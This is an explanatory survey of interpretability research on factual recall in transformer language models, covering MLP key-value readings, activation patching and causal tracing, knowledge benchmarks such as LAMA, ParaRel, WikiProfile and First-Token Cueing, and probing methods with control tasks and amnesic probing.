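# Tools and benchmarks for studying how language models store and recall facts

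## Facts in a language model, and what counts as evidence about them

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. After training, it can reproduce many facts about the world. These facts are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Nobody entered the facts individually, and the network contains no lookup table. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, want to know which facts a model holds, which parts of the network recall them, and whether an engineer can correct or delete one fact without disturbing the others. Their evidence comes from question sets, readouts of the model's internal states, interventions on those states, edits to the weights, and models trained on facts that the experimenters chose.

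Most of this work treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as (s, r, o), such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). To test for the fact, an experimenter prompts the model with the subject and relation, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and checks whether it continues with "Paris". When the model does so from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt and no search engine, the answer counts as parametric knowledge.

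Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, turn this test into a definition. They say a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it completes a statement or answers a question with any of a set of accepted answers, such as "Biden" or "Joe Biden". This definition covers only the model's behaviour. A model that answered "Paris" for every French landmark would be right about the Eiffel Tower but wrong about the Roman arena at Nîmes, so one correct answer about the tower would not show that the model knew where it was. We also cannot tell from a correct answer where in the network it came from.

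### From the prompt to the word "Paris"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts out as a learned code for the token. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds two contributions to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

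$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer). Since layers only ever add to the running vector, researchers call it the residual stream: every component reads from it and adds its own output back.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP processes each position separately, so at "Tower" it can use "Eiffel" only if an attention head has already moved information about that word there.

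After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, here "of", and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another function turns the scores into probabilities, and ideally "Paris" gets the highest. Intermediate vectors have the same length as the final one, so the unembedding can also be applied to them to rank tokens at any depth of the network, as *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) explains in describing a tool for exploring these vectors.

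Part of how the model recalls "Paris" can be deduced from this architecture without an experiment. Attention looks only backwards, and "Tower" comes before "is in the city of", so the model computes the same thing at "Tower" whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the height. The answer has to appear at "of". At least one attention head must therefore carry information from the tower's name to a later position, because no other component can. The architecture doesn't determine whether that information is only the landmark's identity, a set of facts about it, or "Paris" itself.

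### Two readings of the MLP layer

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*: for vectors of length $d$, each layer has roughly $8d^2$ weights in its MLP against $4d^2$ in its attention heads. Leaving out some constant terms, they write the MLP as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

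Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights with $d_m$ rows each (usually $d_m = 4d$), and $f$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $d_m$ rows belongs to one neuron. Written out neuron by neuron, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Geva and colleagues read this as a memory with $d_m$ entries. Row $k_i$ is a key, and its product with $x$ measures how well the input matches a certain pattern. Row $v_i$ is the value that the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to the match. If three neurons respond to an input with strengths 0, 2 and 0.5, the layer adds twice the second value and half the third. The only difference from the "neural memories" that earlier researchers had designed is that the strengths need not sum to one. On this reading, the Eiffel Tower could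 have its own neuron, whose key matches the vector at "Tower" and whose value raises the score of "Paris".

Meng and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They take the strengths of all the neurons together, the whole vector $k = f(x \cdot K^\top)$, as a single key, and treat the second matrix as a linear map $W$ from keys to values, $v = Wk$. Such a map can store many pairs at once. Put the keys for many subjects side by side as the columns of one matrix and the desired values as the columns of another; the best $W$ is the one that carries the first matrix onto the second with the least squared error:

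$$W\,[\,k_1 \; k_2 \; \dots\,] \approx [\,v_1 \; v_2 \; \dots\,]$$

In this equation, $k_1$ is the full pattern of activity for one subject, no longer the weights of one neuron. Because the store is linear, it can reproduce arbitrary values exactly for at most $d_m$ keys, which must be linearly independent. Beyond that number, the values can't all be set independently, and two subjects with similar keys get similar values whether or not that is correct.

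The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since $Wk$ is the weighted sum over neurons in other notation. The two readings differ in whether to look for a fact in a single neuron or in a pattern of activity across the layer. Benz and colleagues call them complementary and point out that the memory has a fixed number of keys on the per-neuron view but infinitely many on the per-layer view, since every possible pattern of activity is a key. The readings also lead to different predictions. If the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris depends on one neuron, silencing that neuron should remove the fact and spare most others. If it depends on a pattern across thousands of neurons, silencing one should do little, and a change to $W$ could alter the fact even though no single neuron stores it.

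Many newer models, including the Llama family, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values, each computed from the input with its own vector. The per-layer view still applies. *MuEdit* (2026), a paper on editing facts, takes the gated activity as the key and leaves the map to values unchanged. The per-neuron view is less tidy because each neuron now has two input vectors instead of one key, but it is still used. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer as the same sum over neurons, with the constant terms added back.

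### Observation and intervention

Wang and colleagues divide the methods for looking inside a model into observation and intervention, following a review by Bereska and Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). In observation, the experimenter runs the prompt, records some activations (the numbers that a part of the network computes) and translates them into something a person can understand. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the city, from the recorded vector. Another is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding before the final layer. A third is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In intervention, the experimenter changes something inside the network while it runs and watches the output.

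Suppose a probe recovers the right city from the vector at "Tower". The experimenter built the probe to extract this information, and the model may have no similar mechanism. The vector might even encode only the landmark's identity, with the probe having learned from its training data that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Testing the probe on landmarks absent from its training set guards against this second possibility, but it doesn't show whether the model has a mechanism for extracting the city.

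Wang and colleagues use a weaker standard. They assume that a set of components represents a piece of knowledge if either kind of analysis method gets the right answer out of it. That standard is too lenient for observation, as the probe shows. But they add that claims about how regions work together generally need intervention, whereas either kind of method can address a claim about a single region.

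### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Rome" to a corrupted prompt in which "Colosseum" replaces "Eiffel Tower". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions of copying test different things. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Paris". Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation it replaces was necessary to keep "Paris". Ablation, which sets a component's output to zero or to an average value, also tests necessity.

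Two components, A and B, might each be able to supply "Paris" without the other. Patching the clean A into the corrupted run restores "Paris", so A is sufficient. Corrupting A in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies it, so A is not necessary. The same holds for B. An experimenter who only removed components, one at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither had anything to do with the answer. If the model instead needs A and B together, removing either one destroys "Paris", but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so an experimenter who only restored components, one at a time, would miss both.

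| How A and B combine | Restore A alone | Remove A alone | Remove A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (an OR gate) | "Paris" returns | "Paris" stays | "Paris" disappears |
| Both are needed (an AND gate) | still no "Paris" | "Paris" disappears | "Paris" disappears |

Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. Two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment; had either missed, the bottle would have broken anyway. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the idea of causation behind most of these experiments, which David Hume stated in 1748 and David Lewis formalized in 1973. Under this idea, E depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. By that test, neither rock caused the bottle to break. The problem arises in practice with transformers because they contain what Heimersheim and Nanda describe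 as backup heads, attention heads that become active when another head fails.

A component mediates the recall of "Paris" if swapping the subject changes the output through that component. Meng and colleagues measure this with causal tracing, a procedure that corrupts the subject with random noise and compares the probability of "Paris" across runs. The total effect is its probability in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of one internal state is the gain in probability from restoring that state alone while the subject stays corrupted. In an invented example, if "Paris" has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after the restoration, the total effect is 0.75 and the indirect effect is 0.45.

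Indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, so the 60 percent in this case can't be read as a share of the credit. The shares would sum to 200 percent in the OR gate, where A and B each have an indirect effect equal to the total effect, and to zero in the AND gate.

A component's position in the network also affects the results. A component restored late in the network already contains the results of earlier computation from the clean run. At the extreme, restoring the final vector at "of" always brings back "Paris", because the unembedding uses only that vector, so the result is no evidence of where the fact came from. Showing that a component is necessary can be just as uninformative. Ablating it may destroy the answer because it handles English, or statements about places in general. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to use a second prompt that differs from the first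 in one chosen way. Changing the landmark identifies the components that process the landmark, and changing "city" to "country" identifies those that select which attribute to report.

Causal dependence is also not always transitive. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller retells an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, an early MLP may change what a later attention head does, and that head may matter for the answer "Paris", yet removing the MLP may leave the answer unchanged. Mueller expects this to be the norm in neural networks, except at bottlenecks through which everything must pass, such as the entire residual stream at the end of a layer.

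For these reasons, a single patching result is weak support for an account of how a model recalls a fact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets a stricter standard: restoring the components should bring the behaviour back, ablating them should destroy it, replacing them with something simpler should preserve it, and all three results should hold on examples that weren't used to find the components.

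### Three senses of "localized"

Claims about where a model stores its facts often mean different things in different papers. An August 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, distinguishes three claims.

A fact can be localized in three senses: readable, causally used, and editable. It is readable from a small part of the network if some decoder can reliably recover it from that part, on cases the decoder has not seen. The same information may also be available elsewhere, so a claim that the fact sits mainly in that part needs a comparison with other parts of equal size. A fact is causally used in a small part if intervening there changes the model's answer in the predicted way and leaves the model otherwise working normally. A claim of causal use should state whether the part is necessary for the answer, sufficient for it, or both. A fact is editable in a small region if changing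 the weights there changes the fact, including when the question is rephrased, and leaves unrelated facts intact. Making such changes is called knowledge editing. To show that a region is special in this last sense, an experimenter has to try the same kind of edit, with the same budget, in other regions.

In the Paris example, a fact can be readable from a vector that the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe finds "Paris" in the vector at the word "city" because an attention head has copied information about the tower there, but nothing later in the network uses that vector. Replacing it then doesn't change the answer. At "Tower", the model can use a vector before the fact is readable from it, at least with the unembedding as the decoder. An early-layer vector there may give no hint of "Paris" when decoded this way, because it so far encodes only which landmark is meant, but swapping in the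 Colosseum's vector still changes the answer to "Rome".

The best place to edit a fact can differ from where the model stores or uses it. An engineer could change a late MLP so that it pushes strongly towards "Rome" whenever it receives information about the Eiffel Tower. The model would then place the tower in Rome across many phrasings, with the edit overriding the original association, which would remain intact in earlier layers. This would show that the late MLP can control the answer, but not that it held the fact before the edit. Conversely, an attention head that carries the city of every landmark to the end of the prompt may be indispensable for "Paris" but a poor place to edit, because any change to its weights would also disturb the other landmarks.

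All three claims also depend on the unit of analysis. Saying that a fact is in one layer is different from saying that it is in one neuron, and a fact that involves thousands of neurons may correspond to a single direction in activation space.

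## Question sets that test what a model knows

Before looking for where a model stores a fact, a researcher has to establish that the model has learned it, usually by asking it questions. Standard question sets for this purpose date from 2019. Their designers have had to account for two kinds of error, because a model can get a badly worded question wrong even if it has learned the fact, and can also guess the right answer without having learned it.

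### Blanks, paraphrases and popularity

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Most of its facts come from databases, including up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 Wikidata relations. The researchers wrote one sentence template by hand for each of these relations. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank, and the main score is the share of facts for which the right token ranks first. Every answer has to be a single token, which rules out many names.

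Petroni and colleagues found that other templates worked better for some relations and worse for others, so they called the score a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work that supported this, in which varied prompts significantly raised the scores of BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words. Adding a relevant passage to the prompt also raised its scores, but then the answer no longer comes from the weights alone.

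The score is a lower bound only if every right answer reflects knowledge. A model can also guess the most common answer for a relation, or infer a birthplace in Italy from an Italian-sounding name. *K-Adapter* (2020) describes LAMA-UHN, a filtered version that leaves out questions that are easy to answer from the names alone. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that on this version the smaller BERT model's score fell from 32.5 to 23.3 percent on the Wikidata facts and from 11.4 to 5.7 percent on a set of facts about births and deaths. Not all of that drop is due to guessing, because the filter also removes facts that the model may know.

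Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel to measure whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. The set, described in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, has 328 paraphrases for 38 relations. Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings whose answers agree, out of $n(n-1)/2$ pairs for $n$ wordings. If a model answers "Paris" to three wordings and "Rome" to a fourth, three of the six pairs agree and its consistency is 0.5. Elazar and colleagues found poor consistency in every model they tested, with large differences between relations.

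A model that gave the wrong answer "Rome" to all four wordings would be perfectly consistent, so *UniArk* (2024) also measures consistency among correct answers. Consistency makes sense only for relations with one right object, because a model that names two different official languages of Switzerland has not contradicted itself. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) therefore keeps only the single-object relations. Like the original ParaRel study, it restricts the model to answers that occur in the data for the relation, which makes guessing easier.

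On PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, models are less accurate when the question is about a less popular entity. Researchers have usually attributed this to limited capacity, but accuracy alone can't establish that, because a rare fact may be missing from the weights or may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. Guessing can also distort the comparison if the answers for famous entities are easier to guess.

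### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed the WikiProfile benchmark to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones. In one of their examples, a model is asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" If it fails to answer "Oasis", it may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from this question (a lost key). WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. In February 2026 they reported results for 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

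Each fact links two entities in an article. The first to appear is the subject and the second is the object. Their relation can be more complicated than a database would allow. Two of the ten tasks test whether the model has encoded the fact. Both give the model the article's opening, about 100 words ending just before the object. One task has the model continue the text, and the other replaces the unfinished last sentence with a question about the object.

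Four more tasks test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two are direct questions, whose answer is the fact's object, and two are reverse questions, whose answer is the fact's subject. Each direction has one question worded closely to the article and one phrased as an ordinary user might ask it. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

The model answers every question eight times, with random sampling. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, a label that includes refusals. The grade for question $q$ is

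$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

The calculation leaves out partly correct and other answers. For example, a model that declined to answer seven questions and answered one correctly would get a grade of 1.

A model encodes a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. One success in a suitable context is enough to show that the fact is stored, even if the model fails in another context, because a chat model may continue the article in some other sensible way. Knowledge, as Calderon and colleagues define it, requires the model to answer correctly even when the wording or direction of the question changes, so a single failure counts against it.

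One of the benchmark's facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. The grades in this table are invented:

| Task | Correct | Incorrect | Not counted | Grade | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 | no |
| Question after the article's opening | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | yes |
| Who was the bassist? (close to the article) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | yes |
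| Who was the bassist? (conversational) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | yes |
| Which band did he form? (close to the article) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 | yes |
| Which band did he form? (conversational) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | no |

The second row is enough to count the fact as encoded, but the grade of exactly 0.5 in the last row doesn't pass, so the fact is classified as "encoded but not known". One more correct answer in the last row would have changed that result. When Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, the percentages changed but the main pattern stayed the same.

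They also test knowledge a second time with thinking switched on, meaning that the model generates intermediate text before its answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because the model was trained to do so. A fact counts as recalled with thinking if the model then passes all four questions, and as a recall failure if it still fails any of them.

### How much the models recall

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25 to 33 percent of all the facts. The study's results section gives this range as 26 to 34 percent. The table covers seven of the 13 models. Its figures are percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which is the second column divided by the first.

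| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded, never recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
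| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored more facts and recalled a larger share of the facts they stored. From 1 to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent of facts, and direct recall rose from 6 to 47 percent of encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but don't necessarily recall better. Recall failures did become more common with size, but a small model has few encoded facts that it could fail to recall.

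Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly. This range applies to models whose developers trained them to think. Among facts that these models had not encoded, thinking recovered at most 20 percent. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking might make answers more varied, so that at least one of eight is more likely to be right.
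- It might let the model deduce the fact from other facts.
- It might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

The thinking-trained models also became more consistent and gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts, so greater variety can't explain their results. The Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time.

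Choosing between deduction and retrieval is harder. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval because each fact takes only one step and because thinking helped mostly with encoded facts. They acknowledge that deduction could explain part of the second pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

To study popularity, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models have stored most rare facts and mainly have trouble recalling them. Popularity affected encoding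 much more in small models.

The scoring rules alone could produce some of this contrast. Suppose a model passed each task independently, with probability 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones. If a fact counts as encoded when the model passes at least one of two tasks, 99.8 percent of popular facts and 97.8 percent of rare ones would count as encoded. If a fact counts as known only when the model passes all four tasks, 81 and 52 percent would count as known. The recall gap would be far wider than the encoding gap even though every task was equally hard. Real tasks are neither independent nor equally hard, so this doesn't refute the conclusion, but comparing one encoding task with one knowledge question would test it more cleanly.

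Reversed questions provide a better comparison because the scoring rule is the same in both directions. A model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't produce A when given B, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question asked for the object and 74 percent when it asked for the subject. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reversed questions. The encoding tasks also ask for the object, which could favour the direct questions, but the difference remained when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded.

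In multiple-choice form, the disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only at producing the answer. But a model can also pick the right option by ruling out the other three, so the result is stronger evidence that the model has some relevant information than that it has stored the reverse fact.

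Thinking narrowed both gaps. GPT-5's gap between directions fell from 9 points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap in recall between popular and rare facts fell from 21.4 points to 12.5.

Wording had no significant effect on overall success rates in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the ParaRel results, because a model can do equally well on two wordings but fail on different facts with each, and ParaRel's consistency score counts those differences.

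### Could the passage give the answer away?

The claim that "empty shelves" (facts a model never stored) are rare depends on the encoding tasks, which give the model about 100 words of the article. A capable model might work out the missing word from such a passage without having stored the fact. For example, if a passage says that an airline is based in Johannesburg, any model with some knowledge of geography can fill in "South Africa".

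To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose objects that a reader could not guess from the preceding text. The airline is one of the bad choices listed in their instructions. Further checks removed passages that had more than one plausible completion or gave strong hints, such as an article on the Strait of Hormuz that included its Persian name just before the answer "Iran". Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 remained. The researchers also tested encoding only with thinking switched off, so that the model could not write out a chain of deductions.

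These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. A model can still combine clues internally when it generates no intermediate text. The filter also relies on a single model to identify guessable facts, and a stronger model may guess more. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3 percent of the facts, so the passages don't give most answers away to a weak model, but GPT-5 may be able to deduce more. One could measure the guessing rate by running the same tasks on facts that arose after a model's training ended, since any correct answers would have to come from the passage or from general knowledge.

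Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 percent of 4,160 answers. To check the questions, the researchers reviewed 237 facts on which four leading models had each failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. They found three errors among 50 facts on which three of the four had failed. Faulty questions therefore account for some apparent recall failures, but probably only a small share.

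### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, an October 2026 preprint, Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave models a much smaller hint than a 100-word passage. Their method, First-Token Cueing, starts the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and lets the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. Their main results include only answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the hint would be the whole answer.

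The cue corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 percent of errors, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrongly without a cue. The cue corrected 46.7 percent of those errors but made 4.2 percent of the correct answers wrong. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In most models, the correct first token alone fixed more errors than the number that needed a prefix of any particular longer length.

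Sok and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply afterwards. First-token entropy alone predicted whether an answer would be right nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer.

These results don't show that the model had stored the facts, because the first token is itself a clue. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place may guess "Paris" on hearing that the city begins with "P". To separate recognition from such guessing, Sok and colleagues ran a crossed-cue control. They took questions whose correct first token was not among the model's top candidates, and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a place. They gave each question its own correct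 first token in one run and its partner's in another. They also matched the pairs so that the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities beforehand.

If the cue worked only by narrowing the options, a model should continue "P" for Paris and "L" for London with equal confidence. Sok and colleagues measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. All figures in the table except the number of questions are percentages, and the last three columns give the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

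| Model | Questions | Correct start continued more confidently | No cue | Start chosen by confidence | Correct start supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0 | 26.9 | 29.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

All four models distinguished the correct start from the wrong one more often than chance, which would be 50 percent in the second numerical column. Choosing the start that the model continued more confidently gave about a third to two thirds of the improvement that the correct start gave. A changed answer is not evidence of recognition, because correct and wrong starts made models abandon their original answer at similar rates. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on 74 percent of questions with the correct start and 78 percent with the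 wrong one.

The preference for the correct start shows that the models had some information about the question beyond the type of answer and how common its first token was, but that information could be partial. A model that linked the 1900 Olympics to France, but to no particular city, would also continue "P" more easily than "L". The control is therefore evidence that recall failures occur across many questions, but it does not identify which facts the models had stored.

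Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with sampled reasoning. They had the model reason through each question 16 times and counted a success if any answer was right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this solved 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected and 59 percent of all the model's errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent. Sok and colleagues say that Calderon and colleagues use this same criterion to decide that a model has encoded a fact, but WikiProfile tests encoding with thinking switched off and requires more than half of the graded answers to be right. One right answer in 16 attempts can also come from deduction or luck.

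The models could rarely find the correct start themselves. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and score the resulting answers. Two thirds of the questions had a correct answer among them, but accuracy improved little because the model usually continued its own wrong start with more confidence than the correct one.

### From answers to locations

Because an answer is the output of the whole network, two models could give identical answers to every WikiProfile question even if one held a fact in a few neurons and the other spread it over many layers. When Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded", they mean only that it is somewhere in the weights, assuming the passage didn't give it away. The "first" in First-Token Cueing refers to the token's position in the answer, and every layer of the network helps compute that token.

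Several internal faults could cause the same recall failure. The early layers might not identify the entity in the question, an attention head might fail to carry the relevant information to the end of the prompt, or a later layer might favour a competing answer. Changing the question would often not reveal which fault caused the wrong answer, so researchers need access to the model's activations to distinguish them. Some researchers have used probes on these activations to find hidden knowledge, meaning correct answers that the model fails to output.

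Outside researchers can't record or replace activations in closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and they can't edit the weights. Most closed models also don't provide the probabilities of their output tokens, which is one reason why Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. The confidence measure in the crossed-cue control requires those probabilities, so it would not work on most closed models. Outsiders therefore have to judge what a closed model knows from its answers. Collecting and grading these for all of WikiProfile costs about $500 per frontier model.

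## Reading facts from internal states with probes and vocabulary projections

Researchers have two main ways to look for a fact in a model's recorded activations. They can train a probe on labelled examples to predict one chosen property, or use a vocabulary projection, which turns an activation into scores over the model's output tokens. The simplest vocabulary projection needs no training.

### Building a probe

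Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vector at the last token of a landmark's name contains its city, and every landmark in the data is in either Paris or Rome. The researcher runs the model on the names, records the vector $h$ at one layer for each name, and labels it with the correct city. A linear probe computes

$$P(\text{Paris} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe gives the correct city a high probability. The language model's own weights don't change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on landmarks that were not in the training data, and usually repeats the process for every layer.

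Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used this method to predict whether a user's request calls for outside information, computation, or an action such as booking a flight. They recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt, trained a separate probe for each of these three properties at every layer, and chose the best layers on a validation set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three properties right on 94 percent of 920 test requests. Some of this accuracy could come from telltale words, so Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the wording of the requests and on sentence embeddings from another model. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat the best of these classifiers by 20 to 24 percentage points in all four language models they tested.

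A probe for facts needs the same comparison, because a classifier given only the names can predict that anything called "Palazzo" is in Rome. If the probe does no better than that classifier, its accuracy is no evidence that the model has stored the locations.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorizing from its training labels which landmark is in which city. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They compared a real task, predicting grammatical labels such as "noun" and "verb", with a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorized which label goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity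 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Take two probes for the Paris-or-Rome question, each tested on new sentences about the same landmarks:

| | Real cities | Random cities | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Probe B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Probe B is less accurate than Probe A but gives stronger evidence that the city is readable from the vectors. Probe A can memorize almost any assignment of cities to landmarks, so it might have scored nearly as well on a model that had never learned where the landmarks were. Probe B did no better than guessing when cities were assigned at random, so its 80 percent accuracy on the real cities must come from some regularity that connects the vectors to those cities.

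Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were much more selective.

Control tasks of this kind are informative only if the same words or landmarks appear in training and testing. If all the test landmarks are new, no probe can predict their randomly assigned cities, so accuracy on the control task falls to chance. Memorization is then less of a concern, and comparing the probe with a names-only classifier is a more useful check.

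### Removing what the probe found

A selective probe may still find information that the model never uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for this by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. To remove what a linear probe with weights $w$ has found, the experimenter subtracts the part of the vector that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

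After the experimenter removes the direction one probe uses to read a property, a new probe can often still find the property along another direction. The experimenter therefore keeps training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then continues its computation from the altered vector. If it still gives the same answer, the removed directions were not necessary for that answer. If the answer changes, the experimenter compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions, since any removal can do some harm. In experiments on BERT, a probe's accuracy for a property did not predict how much the model's word predictions worsened when researchers removed that property.

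The model may still use the city even if its answer doesn't change, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and a later layer may recompute the city from the landmark's identity. Removing the city may also remove related information, such as the country or the local language, and that loss could be what changes the answer.

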